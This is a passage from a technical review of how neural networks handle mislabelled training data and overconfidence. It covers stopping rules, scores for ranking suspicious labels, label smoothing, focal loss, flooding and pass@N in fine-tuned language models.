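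| Stopping rule | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final epoch | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss levels off | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 examples | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 examples | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 examples | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
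| Label Wave (k = 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Up to ρ = 0.4, the differences between peak complexity, noisy validation and Label Wave were not statistically significant. At ρ = 0.8, stopping at peak complexity lost almost as much as training to the end, because the peak came long after the best epoch, when the networks had already memorised most of the false labels.

Both rules that still worked under heavy noise use only the predicted classes, not the confidence. Rescaling the logits can shift the complexity peak, but it would therefore not affect either rule.

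The ranking was the same on clothing pictures, under pair-flip noise and with other training methods. Under pair-flip noise, peak complexity lost only 4 to 5 points on average, while Label Wave and noisy validation with 1,000 examples lost 0.7 to 2.0. The comparison slightly favors noisy validation, because the validation images came from the test set and took nothing away from the training data.

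Label Wave's averaging window matters at high noise. At ρ = 0.8, the loss in test accuracy grew from 1.1 points with no averaging to 3.0 with three epochs and 5.6 with five, because averaging delays the minimum while test accuracy is falling quickly. Patience made no difference at noise rates from 0.2 to 0.8. With clean labels, memorisation causes no rise to detect, and the median stopping epoch moved from 12 to 37 as patience grew from 3 to 10. This did little harm, because test accuracy hardly changed over those epochs.

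### Ranking training labels by suspicion

Stopping training early limits the damage from wrong labels but leaves them in the data. To find them, engineers can score each training example by how suspicious its label looks and check the most suspicious ones first. Such scores are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example is ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

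Baygorrea and Gomes averaged several scores over the first 10, 25 or 50 epochs. Only the last score in this table uses the label.

| Score | First 10 epochs, ρ = 0.2 | First 10 epochs, ρ = 0.8 | First 50 epochs, ρ = 0.2 | First 50 epochs, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.831 | 0.571 |
| Low confidence | 0.690 | 0.605 | 0.889 | 0.587 |
| Small gap between the two largest probabilities | 0.687 | 0.604 | 0.913 | 0.588 |
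| Large variation of the probabilities over time | 0.619 | 0.438 | 0.969 | 0.589 |
| Frequent changes of predicted class | 0.554 | 0.572 | 0.928 | 0.659 |
| High loss on the given label | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.722 |

Early in training, loss on the given label is far better than confidence or entropy at finding wrong labels. Take two clear images of a 3, one labelled "3" and the other "4", and suppose a network trained at ρ = 0.4 has learned the classes but has not memorized any individual labels. It gives both images a probability of 0.6 for "3" and about 0.044 for "4". Their entropy, confidence and gap are identical, so no score based on the outputs alone can tell them apart. But the loss is 0.51 for the image labelled "3" and 3.11 for the image labelled "4".

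Under uniform noise, whether a label is wrong does not depend on the image. Scores that ignore the label can therefore beat chance only because training on that label has already changed the network's output. They depend on the early stages of memorisation, when a false label pulls the output away from the true class and makes it less certain. This is why most of these scores improved at ρ = 0.2 when Baygorrea and Gomes averaged over more epochs.

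Loss on the given label becomes a weaker signal for the opposite reason. Once the network has memorised a false label, its loss is close to zero, like that of a correct label. How much this matters depends on how far apart the two losses were early in training. If a network has learned the classes and the amount of noise but no individual labels, a wrong label has a loss 3.6 nats higher than a correct one at ρ = 0.2, but only 0.8 nats higher at ρ = 0.8. At the higher rate, such a network should give even a correct label a probability of only 0.2. It must therefore memorise many correct labels too, so the losses on correct and wrong labels fall together.

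Other scores that use the label have the same strength. One, EL2N, measures the distance between the output probabilities and the label. Over the first ten epochs, its AUROC was within 0.001 of the loss's in every run, since both depend mainly on the probability of the given label. Average complexity was the weakest score over 50 epochs, and at ρ = 0.6 and 0.8 it more often than not ranked correct labels as more suspicious than wrong ones.

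These AUROCs come from handwritten digits, most of which are easy to recognise. In harder datasets, unusual images with correct labels can also have a high loss for many epochs, so removing every high-loss example would discard some of the most informative ones.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

A single network may learn a false label early by chance, which makes the label look correct. Training several networks from different starting weights reduces this problem. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks and the Identification of Noisy Labels*, found that such networks learn a correctly labelled example at about the same time but a mislabelled one at widely different times.

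Their method, DisagreeNet, records how many of the networks predict the given label of each example after each epoch, and averages this share over training:

ELP = average over epochs of (networks that predict the given label / all networks)

Suppose ten networks train for ten epochs. If all of them predict a correct label from epoch 3 on, its ELP (ensemble learning pace) is 0.8. If five of them predict a false label from epoch 6 on and the other five only at epoch 10, its ELP is 0.3. DisagreeNet then fits two distributions to the scores, divides the examples where the two curves cross, and flags the lower group as mislabelled. The fraction of examples in that group is its estimate of the noise rate, so the method does not require the rate as an input.

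ELP is the average, over the networks, of the share of epochs in which each one predicted the label. Despite the method's name, it does not measure disagreement separately. Two labels with the same average learning time get the same score even if the networks agreed about one and not the other. More networks therefore help mainly by averaging out random variation between training runs, and Shwartz and colleagues' results fit this. The table gives the F1 score, which is high only if most flagged labels are wrong and most wrong labels are flagged.

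| Data and noise | 1 network | 4 networks | 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform, 10% | 0.605 | 0.906 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform, 40% | 0.954 | 0.952 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10, pair-flip, 10% | 0.355 | 0.631 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-10, pair-flip, 40% | 0.739 | 0.826 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, pair-flip, 40% | 0.594 | 0.614 | 0.620 |

Adding networks helped a lot on CIFAR-10 when few labels were wrong, but one network was enough with 40% uniform noise. On CIFAR-100 with 40% pair-flip noise, even ten networks left many mistakes. Shwartz and colleagues also tried replacing the share of networks with the average loss or the average margin of the given label. All three scores worked well under uniform noise, but ELP was much better under pair-flip noise.

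A new network trained without the flagged labels reached 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise. A network trained only on correct labels reached 94.1%, and one trained after removing the same share of examples at random reached 81.6%.

Agreement between networks can also serve as a signal for stopping training. Shwartz and colleagues compute a score by adding the square root of the share of training examples whose label every network predicts to the square root of the share whose label no network predicts. With 20% wrong labels, networks that have learned the classes perfectly but memorised none of the wrong labels score √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.34. If each of ten networks then memorises a different random half of the wrong labels, almost every wrong label is predicted by some networks but not others, and the score drops to 0.91. It rises to 1 when every network has memorised all the wrong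 labels. In their experiments, the score fell when test accuracy fell. For linear regression, they proved under some assumptions that agreement falls as overfitting grows.

### Natural errors and larger models

Annotators' mistakes are harder to detect than random ones because they often follow patterns. Shwartz and colleagues tested DisagreeNet on two image collections with natural labeling errors. In a collection of animal photos, it estimated that 7.8% of the labels were wrong, close to the presumed 8%, and removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy from 84.1% to 85.1%. In a large collection of clothing photos from online shops, it estimated 17%, less than half of the presumed 38%, while a method based on the margin of the given label estimated 10.7%. Removing the examples DisagreeNet flagged raised accuracy from 69% to 70.8%.

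We would expect such low estimates if many of the mistakes are systematic. When annotators regularly confuse two kinds of jacket, the networks can learn the confusion as a general rule, early in training and at about the same time. The false labels then have a low loss and a high ELP. The clothing networks also hardly overfitted during training, so a stopping rule would have helped little.

Label Wave did well on natural labeling errors in smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with human labels, about 40% of them wrong, the epoch it chose was within 0.5 percentage points of the best one. But this compares only epochs from a single run, and even at the best epoch, the network may still make systematic mistakes that it learned early in training. Validation on noisy labels can miss these mistakes too, because the held-out labels contain the same annotator errors, and a network that learns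 them scores higher.

The evidence for plain entropy and confidence is narrower. In Baygorrea and Gomes's comparison, these scores and peak complexity were tested only on artificial noise, in one small perceptron. The tests of Label Wave went up to a 101-layer ResNet, and DisagreeNet used image networks, the largest with at least 50 layers. All of these networks are far smaller than current language models, and some of the methods would be awkward to apply at that scale. DisagreeNet multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of networks. Label Wave looks for a turning point over repeated passes through the data, so it doesn't suit a model that sees most of its text only once.

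## What happens to generalisation when confidence is restrained or forced

Entropy, loss and agreement between networks can show that confidence and overfitting occur together, but not that one causes the other. To test for a cause, researchers change a network's confidence and measure what happens to its accuracy.

### Changing confidence after training

Temperature scaling is the cleanest test of whether restraining confidence improves accuracy, because it changes only the confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and measured an expected calibration error of 17.5%. Dividing the logits by 2.1 lowered it to 3.4%. The test error stayed at 23.3%, since temperature scaling never changes the predicted classes. Inflated probabilities therefore don't themselves cause wrong classifications. If high confidence harms accuracy, it must do so during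 training, by changing the gradients and so the weights.

Changing the softmax temperature can change a model's output when a second algorithm uses the probabilities. Translation systems build a sentence word by word and keep the partial sentences with the highest total probability, so a different temperature can lead to a different sentence. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, by Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, reports that a higher temperature slightly improved the output of an English-to-German system, but that changing the training targets through label smoothing improved it more.

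### Giving the logits a finite optimum

The training method that *Rethinking the Inception Architecture* proposed against full confidence is label smoothing. It moves a share α of the target probability from the label to all N classes equally:

q = 1 − α + α/N for the label, and α/N for every other class

Under label smoothing, the gradient on each logit is still p − q, the predicted probability minus the target, but it reaches zero at finite logits. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the label has a probability of 0.91 and its logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01) = 4.5. When the gap is 10, plain cross-entropy has a gradient of −0.0004 on the label's logit, so training still raises it slightly, whereas the smoothed loss has a gradient of +0.09, so training lowers it.

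Pereyra and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the predictive entropy from the loss, which makes confident outputs more costly:

loss = −ln p(y) − β H(p)

The gradient of the entropy on the logit of class k is pₖ(−ln pₖ − H). If the rivals share the remaining probability equally, the gradients of the two terms cancel when

(lead over each rival) × p(y) = 1/β

With ten classes, this happens at a lead of 2.1 and a confidence of only 0.48 when β = 1, and at a lead of 10 and a confidence of 0.9996 when β = 0.1.

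Pereyra and colleagues compared both methods with networks that used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Lower numbers are better in every row except translation.

| Task and measure | Dropout only | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, test error | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10, test error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |
| Speech recognition, share of wrong speech sounds | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |
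| Translation, BLEU (overlap with human translations) | 23.4 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| Predicting the next word, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |

Most of these gains are small. On CIFAR-10 the best β was 0.1, which allows almost full confidence, so a lower ceiling on confidence can hardly explain the improvement. There was no improvement when the researchers added altered copies of the images to the training set. Better calibration alone could have lowered perplexity, because perplexity is the exponential of the test loss. The speech results are the best evidence here for a real gain in accuracy.

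Label smoothing improves calibration much more than accuracy. Müller and colleagues used it to lower the ECE of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.024, close to the 0.021 they got with temperature scaling. In a separate comparison with stronger smoothing, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 72.7%. On ImageNet, smoothing lowered the ECE from 0.071 to 0.035, and accuracy was 80.9% with or without it.

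### Making gradients fade sooner

Focal loss lowers confidence without giving the logits a finite optimum. It multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the label's probability grows:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

Here p is the probability of the label. The gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient times

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

With γ = 3, this factor is 1.29 at p = 0.1, 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. Poorly fitted examples contribute slightly more than under cross-entropy, and well-fitted ones contribute almost nothing. The loss still reaches zero only at a probability of one, but the gradient falls roughly like e^(−(γ+1)m) instead of e⁻ᵐ, where m is the combined lead. For a linear classifier, the earlier calculation now gives logits that grow like ln t/(γ + 1), which for γ = 3 is a quarter as fast as under cross-entropy.

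Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two losses on 11 combinations of data and network, using γ = 5 for labels with a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest. Some of their results:

| Data and network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, focal loss | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5% | 4.5% | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 21.0% | 3.7% | 24.5% | 22.7% |
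| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.4% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 4.5% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Newsgroup posts, convolutional network | 17.9% | 6.9% | 26.7% | 28.0% |

Focal loss gave a lower ECE in ten of the 11 combinations, each time by a factor of two or more, and in all 11 after temperature scaling. It had no consistent effect on accuracy, with test error lower in six combinations and higher in five. The results count against the idea that examples must keep supplying gradient after the network has fitted them, at least when most labels are correct. But with γ of 7 or more, the gradient nearly vanishes at a probability of about 0.5 and training fails.

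### Delaying and hastening saturation

Chen and colleagues tested their suspicion about early saturation by moving it in both directions. In Noisy Softmax, they subtract a random positive amount from the label's logit during training:

z_y − a ‖w‖ ‖x‖ (1 − cos θ) |ξ|

Here x is the feature vector entering the last layer, w is the weight vector of the labelled class, θ is the angle between them, ξ is a standard normal variable and a sets the strength of the noise. The network must increase the labelled class's lead over the other classes further before the example saturates. The noise fades as x aligns with w and θ shrinks.

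Subtracting the random amount lowered the test error on CIFAR-100 from 31.8% to 28.5%. When Chen and colleagues added it instead, the outputs saturated sooner and the error ended near 37%. Noise that could take either sign left the error close to that of ordinary softmax. The noise was of comparable size in all three versions, so the differences in error came from its direction. Size also mattered, as the largest noise they tried raised the error to 35.2%.

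This is the most direct evidence that early saturation can reduce accuracy, but the harmful version does more than raise confidence. It adds most to the logits of examples whose features fit their class badly, which are the ones the network most needs to learn from. Their loss therefore becomes low before the network has learned them, and the final error of 37% may come from these hard examples losing their gradient. Chen and colleagues also offer a second explanation for the beneficial version, that subtracting noise has the same effect as training on extra, harder examples. This is consistent with its benefit on small training sets, such as one of only 600 handwritten digits, where it reduced the error from 3.8% to 2.5%.

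### Keeping the training loss above zero

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, let a network fit its labels but keep its average loss near a chosen level b. Their method, called flooding, replaces the loss L with

|L − b| + b

Above b, training proceeds as usual. Below b the gradient changes sign and training raises the loss again.

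When networks were trained on the original labels with altered copies of the images, flooding raised accuracy from 88.1% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 63.7% on CIFAR-100. Without those copies, flooding slightly lowered accuracy on both datasets. At the best flood level b, the network often still predicted every training label correctly, so any benefit did not depend on leaving some labels unfitted.

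The gains were larger with wrong labels. Ishida and colleagues trained networks on 100 to 200 synthetic examples from two classes and flipped 10% of the labels. In three such tasks, flooding raised final accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points. When they kept the best epoch of every run, flooding's advantage shrank to between 1 and 4 points, so flooding and early stopping prevent much of the same damage. The best b rose with the noise. On a task with two interlocking spirals, it averaged 0.03, 0.12 and 0.24 at noise rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, where the noise floors are 0.06, 0.20 and 0.33.

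Flooding is an imprecise test of confidence because it fixes only the average loss. A network could meet the target by being certain of most labels and very unsure of a few. Flooding also keeps the weights moving after the network has fitted the data, and Ishida and colleagues suspect that the weights then drift to regions where small changes to them affect the loss less.

### Softer labels among wrong ones

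Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) found in *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* that label smoothing helps when some labels are wrong, even though its average effect on the loss is the same as that of adding uniform label noise. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels redrawn at random, accuracy rose from 50.7% without smoothing to 56.5% with α = 0.6. With 60% redrawn, it rose from 37.6% to 44.4%. On ImageNet with 20% redrawn, the gain was only 0.7 points.

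They also looked at which training labels the networks had learned. These are their results for a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels redrawn:

| Smoothing α | Correctly labelled images: predicts the true class | Mislabelled images: predicts the true class | Mislabelled images: predicts the false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8% | 39.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.1 | 88.0% | 48.6% | 12.3% |
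| 0.2 | 88.3% | 53.0% | 8.3% |

Smoothing therefore reduced memorisation as well as confidence. Lukasik and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that smoothing acts like a penalty on large weights. In their simplest example, a linear model with a squared loss and centred data, smoothing multiplies all the weights by 1 − α. Like temperature scaling, this leaves the predicted classes unchanged, so the example alone cannot explain the reduced memorisation. With cross-entropy, smoothing can change the predicted classes. In a simulation with 5% of one class mislabelled, the noise shifted the boundary of a linear classifier, and smoothing moved it back.

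Lu, Xu and He (2023), in *Rethinking Label Refurbishment*, found that the best α under uniform noise was as high as 0.8 or 0.9. With ten classes and α = 0.9, the target for the label is only 0.19, so even a network that fits its targets perfectly has very low confidence. It can still be accurate, because the label's target remains the largest. Lu and colleagues also found that the weights of a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise stayed close to their starting values, much as they did under an explicit penalty on moving away. This makes the network less able to memorise individual labels, so the benefit may come from the limit on the weights, with low confidence as a side effect.

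### Forcing confidence helps too

If high confidence itself caused memorisation, raising it should make matters worse. Lu and colleagues compared four methods that alter the training labels. Label smoothing and the confidence penalty lower confidence. The other two raise it:

- **Bootstrapping** mixes each label with the network's own current prediction, which amounts to adding a penalty on high entropy.
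- **Backward correction** subtracts an equal share from every class in the target and scales up the rest, to undo the average effect of uniform noise.

With a suitable strength, each of the four methods beat plain cross-entropy on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. The researchers then reversed label smoothing and the entropy penalty by making α negative, so that smoothing sharpened the labels and the penalty favoured confident outputs. Both reversed versions also beat cross-entropy at most strengths. On CIFAR-10 test images, they made the network very confident in its correct predictions and less confident in its wrong ones.

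Lukasik and colleagues saw the same effect with forward correction, which leaves the labels alone and multiplies the predicted probabilities by the known or assumed noise rates before computing the loss. On ImageNet with 20% noise, it raised accuracy from 70.9% to 73.4%, more than smoothing did. On the mislabelled training images, forward correction mostly raised confidence in the true classes, whereas smoothing mostly lowered confidence in the false labels.

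The noise floor explains why a confident network can do so well here. With ten classes and ρ = 0.4, forward correction turns a probability of one for the true class into 0.6 for that class and 0.044 for each of the others, which is the best possible forecast of the noisy labels. The network therefore reaches the noise floor by being certain of the true class, without memorising anything.

### Which examples keep supplying gradient

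Both kinds of result could arise because generalisation depends on which label the network becomes confident in and which examples still contribute to the gradient afterwards. Liu and colleagues similarly concluded from their analysis of mislabelled examples that, to prevent memorisation, correctly labelled examples must keep a large influence on the gradient while mislabelled ones lose theirs.

Their method, early-learning regularisation, keeps a running average t of the network's past predictions for each training example and adds a term to the loss:

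loss = cross-entropy + λ ln(1 − Σₖ pₖ tₖ)

The new term decreases as the current prediction p agrees more with t, and is lowest when both are certain of the same class. Minimising it therefore increases confidence in whatever the network predicted early on, which is usually the true class even for mislabelled images. Its gradient does not fade at saturation, unlike that of cross-entropy. When p and t are equal and near certainty, the term contributes about −λ/2 to the gradient on the favoured class's logit.

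The next table compares this with other losses for a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among nine other classes. It shows the gradient on the true class's logit for one correctly labelled and one mislabelled example. A negative gradient raises the logit. Mean absolute error is the loss 2(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the label.

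| Loss | Correct label | Wrong label | Accuracy with noisy labels, compared with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.10 | 0.90 | – |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | −0.0004 | 1.00 | About the same |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.89 | Better |
| Forward correction for ρ = 0.4 | −0.09 | 0.11 | Better |
| Bootstrapping, α = 0.7 | −0.31 | −0.01 | Better |
| Early-learning regularisation, λ = 2, t = p | −0.95 | 0.05 | Better |
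| Mean absolute error | −0.18 | 0.02 | Much worse with 100 classes |

Focal loss lowers confidence but gives mislabelled examples even more relative weight than cross-entropy does. In this example, a wrong label has a gradient more than 2,000 times as large as a correct one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report in *ϵ-Softmax* that on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, focal loss reached 58.2% accuracy and cross-entropy 58.5%, so restraining confidence was evidently not enough to improve accuracy there.

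Early-learning regularisation raises confidence and greatly reduces the gradient from wrong labels. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% when 40% of the labels were redrawn at random, and from 53.8% to 73.9% when 80% were. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels changed to a related class, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 73.3%. Wang and colleagues used a different training set-up, so scores can be compared only within each paper.

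Label smoothing fits the explanation less well, because it resists noise even though its gradients in the table resemble those of focal loss. The limit on how far the weights move seems to explain this resistance better. There are probably at least two ways to prevent memorisation, and only one depends on the balance of gradients.

### Outputs that are confident by construction

ϵ-softmax looks like the clearest case of forced confidence. After the usual softmax, it adds a number m to the largest probability and divides all of them by m + 1. With m = 10,000, the leading class always ends up with a probability above 0.9999.

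The theoretical argument for such outputs starts from the sum of the losses for all N possible labels of an example. Call this sum S, and let ℓ be the loss on the true label. Under uniform noise the expected loss on the noisy label is

(1 − ρ) ℓ + ρ (S − ℓ)/(N − 1)

If S is the same for every possible prediction, the noise only rescales ℓ and adds a constant, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the true labels, as long as ρ is below (N − 1)/N. S is always constant for mean absolute error, but in general it isn't for cross-entropy, where it grows without limit as the outputs sharpen. If every output is a fixed distance from certainty, S is constant for losses other than mean absolute error too, and both Lu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues prove that nearly certain outputs come close to this ideal. Their theorems assume that training finds the best classifier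 available, so we can infer little from them about a network partway through memorising.

In practice, ϵ-softmax restrains the logits more than it forces them. When the predicted class matches the label, it multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p/(p + m), which is below 0.0001 for m = 10,000. Training therefore barely raises the label's logit once it is the largest. When the prediction and label differ, the gradient is unchanged, so false labels keep their influence until the network predicts them. Wang and colleagues compare this to early stopping for individual examples.

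Because the modified loss fits clean data less well, they add mean absolute error to it. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Loss | No noise | Uniform noise, 40% | Uniform noise, 80% | Class-dependent noise, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.8% | 39.3% | 7.3% | 41.2% |
| Mean absolute error | 5.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Sum of both, ordinary softmax | 69.3% | 37.0% | 11.7% | 41.5% |
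| Sum of both, m = 100 | 70.6% | 39.4% | 13.1% | 48.5% |
| Sum of both, m = 10,000 | 70.8% | 59.2% | 26.3% | 40.4% |
| Sum of both, m = 100,000 | 67.7% | 56.4% | 22.1% | 7.6% |

The ordinary sum did no better than cross-entropy at 40% uniform noise, so the change to softmax was essential. But the best m differed by a factor of 100 between kinds of noise, and too large a value performed very badly under class-dependent noise. The method also helped with human labelling mistakes, raising accuracy from 55.5% to 61.8% on a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by human annotators.

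### Underfitting

Mean absolute error limits the effect of false labels, but it can also keep a network from learning the true ones. Its gradient on the label's logit is −2p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the label, so labels with a small p have little effect on training. Once the network is confident, these include most false labels, but at the start of training they include the true labels too. With every class equally likely, the initial gradient is −0.18 for ten classes, −0.02 for 100 and −0.002 for 1,000. This is why training with this loss reached only 5.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, even without label noise.

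In *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning* (2023; conference version 2025), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow found the same weakness in other losses. With their existing settings, none of the losses that resisted noise on CIFAR-10 could learn WebVision, a collection of over a million web images in 1,000 classes. To fix this, they added a constant to the label's logit during training, large enough to give the label an average probability of 0.15 in an untrained network. If all logits started out equal, the constant would be about 2.9 for 100 classes and 5.2 for 1,000. With this change, mean absolute error did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, even without label noise.

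Chen and colleagues' harmful version of Noisy Softmax also raised the label's logit. The results differ because poorly fitted examples, where the label's predicted probability p is small, have a large gradient under cross-entropy and a small one under mean absolute error. Raising the logit increases p, which shrinks the cross-entropy gradient and can slow learning. Under mean absolute error, the same increase in apparent confidence enlarges the gradient and can speed up learning.

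Bootstrapping can also underfit because the network ends up training mostly on its own mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the network's own predictions made up more than about 70% of the targets.

### Underconfidence and lost information

Methods that restrain confidence can make a network underconfident. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues measured an ECE of 15.3% with cross-entropy and 15.2% with label smoothing. The cross-entropy network was overconfident and needed a temperature of 1.4, while the label-smoothed network was underconfident and needed a temperature of 0.7. Label smoothing still gave the lower test error, at 47.1% compared with 49.8%. Focal loss also made a film-review classifier underconfident and raised its ECE from 7.4% to 9.2%.

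Under label noise, better accuracy can come with worse calibration. Lukasik and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels redrawn. Plain cross-entropy gave an ECE of 0.111. Label smoothing gave 0.108 with α = 0.1 but 0.156 with α = 0.2, and the forward and backward corrections gave between 0.153 and 0.266. Anyone who needs reliable probabilities would have to recalibrate the networks' outputs afterwards.

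Temperature scaling can correct a network that is underconfident overall, but it cannot restore distinctions that training has removed. Label smoothing gives all wrong classes the same target, which discourages the network from treating some as more plausible than others. Müller and colleagues plotted last-layer features for images of two poodle breeds and a fish called a tench. With ordinary labels, the poodle images varied gradually in how much they resembled a tench, but label smoothing almost erased this variation.

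The loss matters in distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with ordinary labels and dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. Training the teacher with label smoothing lowered its error to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%. The effect can reverse when some labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels redrawn at random, Lukasik and colleagues raised a student's accuracy from 78.0% to 87.1% by smoothing the labels used to train its teacher.

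## Overconfidence in fine-tuned language models

A language model generates text one token at a time. Each step is a softmax classification with thousands of classes, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on example questions and answers, usually with cross-entropy loss. The label at each step is the next token of the example answer, and training pushes that token's probability toward one, as it does for the correct class in image classification.

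A question can have many good answers, unlike a photograph of a cat, which has one correct label. The training data usually contains only one of the good answers. Language models often sample their answers, drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, it will rarely produce any other, even if we ask the same question hundreds of times.

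### The value of a second answer

Suppose that a model has narrowed a certain type of question down to two candidate answers. The first is right for 70% of these questions and the second for the other 30%. If the model always gives the first answer, it succeeds 70% of the time, however often we ask. If it samples the two answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a single attempt succeeds only 58% of the time. But the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right is

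0.7 × (1 − 0.3⁸) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁸) = 0.983

The same calculation works for any probability that the model might give to the first answer:

| Probability of the first answer | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.99 | 69.6% | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 79% | 98.3% |
| 0.53 | 51% | 76% | 99.6% |

The best probability is 1 for one attempt, 0.7 for two and about 0.53 for eight. With eight attempts, even a perfectly calibrated model is too confident for this purpose.

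Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right answer, such as a program that runs tests on code or checks a mathematical proof. For such tasks, researchers report pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is right.

### More training, fewer problems solved

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, found that fine-tuning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@N. They trained Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. The model had to answer each problem without writing out any reasoning.

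| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

After epoch 4, the model solved fewer than half of the problems in 256 attempts at each. With a 7.4% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them, so its successes must have been concentrated on a minority of the problems. On the rest, the right answer had become too improbable to appear in 256 attempts. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which a model that has lost diversity solves each problem either almost always or almost never.

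Chen and colleagues measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the answer formed by taking the most likely token at every step. This probability rose from epoch to epoch, but by the end only a small share of the highly confident answers were right, so the model was overconfident. A 70-billion-parameter version gave similar results.

To find which training examples were harmful, the group also calculated at two points in the first epoch how a small training step on examples the model had not yet seen would change its pass@256 on the test problems. Early in the epoch, training on problems of every difficulty raised pass@256. Near the end, the second-easiest problems no longer helped and the easiest lowered it. Overconfidence can thus hurt pass@N even when the labels are correct and the model has not seen any example twice.

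### A loss for many attempts

To limit confidence, Chen and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss with one that matches how they would use the model. If p is the probability of the whole training answer, their loss is

−ln(1 − (1 − p)^N)

This is minus the logarithm of the chance that N attempts produce that answer at least once. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times

N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

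For N = 1, this factor is always 1, which gives ordinary cross-entropy. For N = 256, it is 0.88 at p = 0.001, 0.21 at p = 0.01 and 0.00003 at p = 0.05. Focal loss also shrinks the gradient of confident examples, but here the gradient nearly vanishes while the answer is still improbable, because 256 attempts would almost certainly include it.

Models trained with this loss stayed much less confident. For each number of attempts N at test time, the best model was one trained with a similar N. A model trained for many attempts did poorly with only a few, so no single setting suited every use.

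The problem was milder when the model wrote out its reasoning first. With cross-entropy, pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9% over five epochs, while pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% by epoch 3 and then fell to 60.9%, a drop about as large as the measurement error. An approximate version of the new loss, trained for 64 attempts, ended at 7.8% for pass@1 and 64.3% for pass@64. Cross-entropy also raised confidence less than it did without the written reasoning, which fits the group's explanation.

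In theorem proving, the researchers applied the loss to each step of a proof. Single models gained at most about two percentage points on MiniF2F, a standard problem set. Together, five models trained with different limits on confidence solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with 39.5% for a cross-entropy model given the same total number of attempts. Much of the benefit therefore came from combining models that searched differently.

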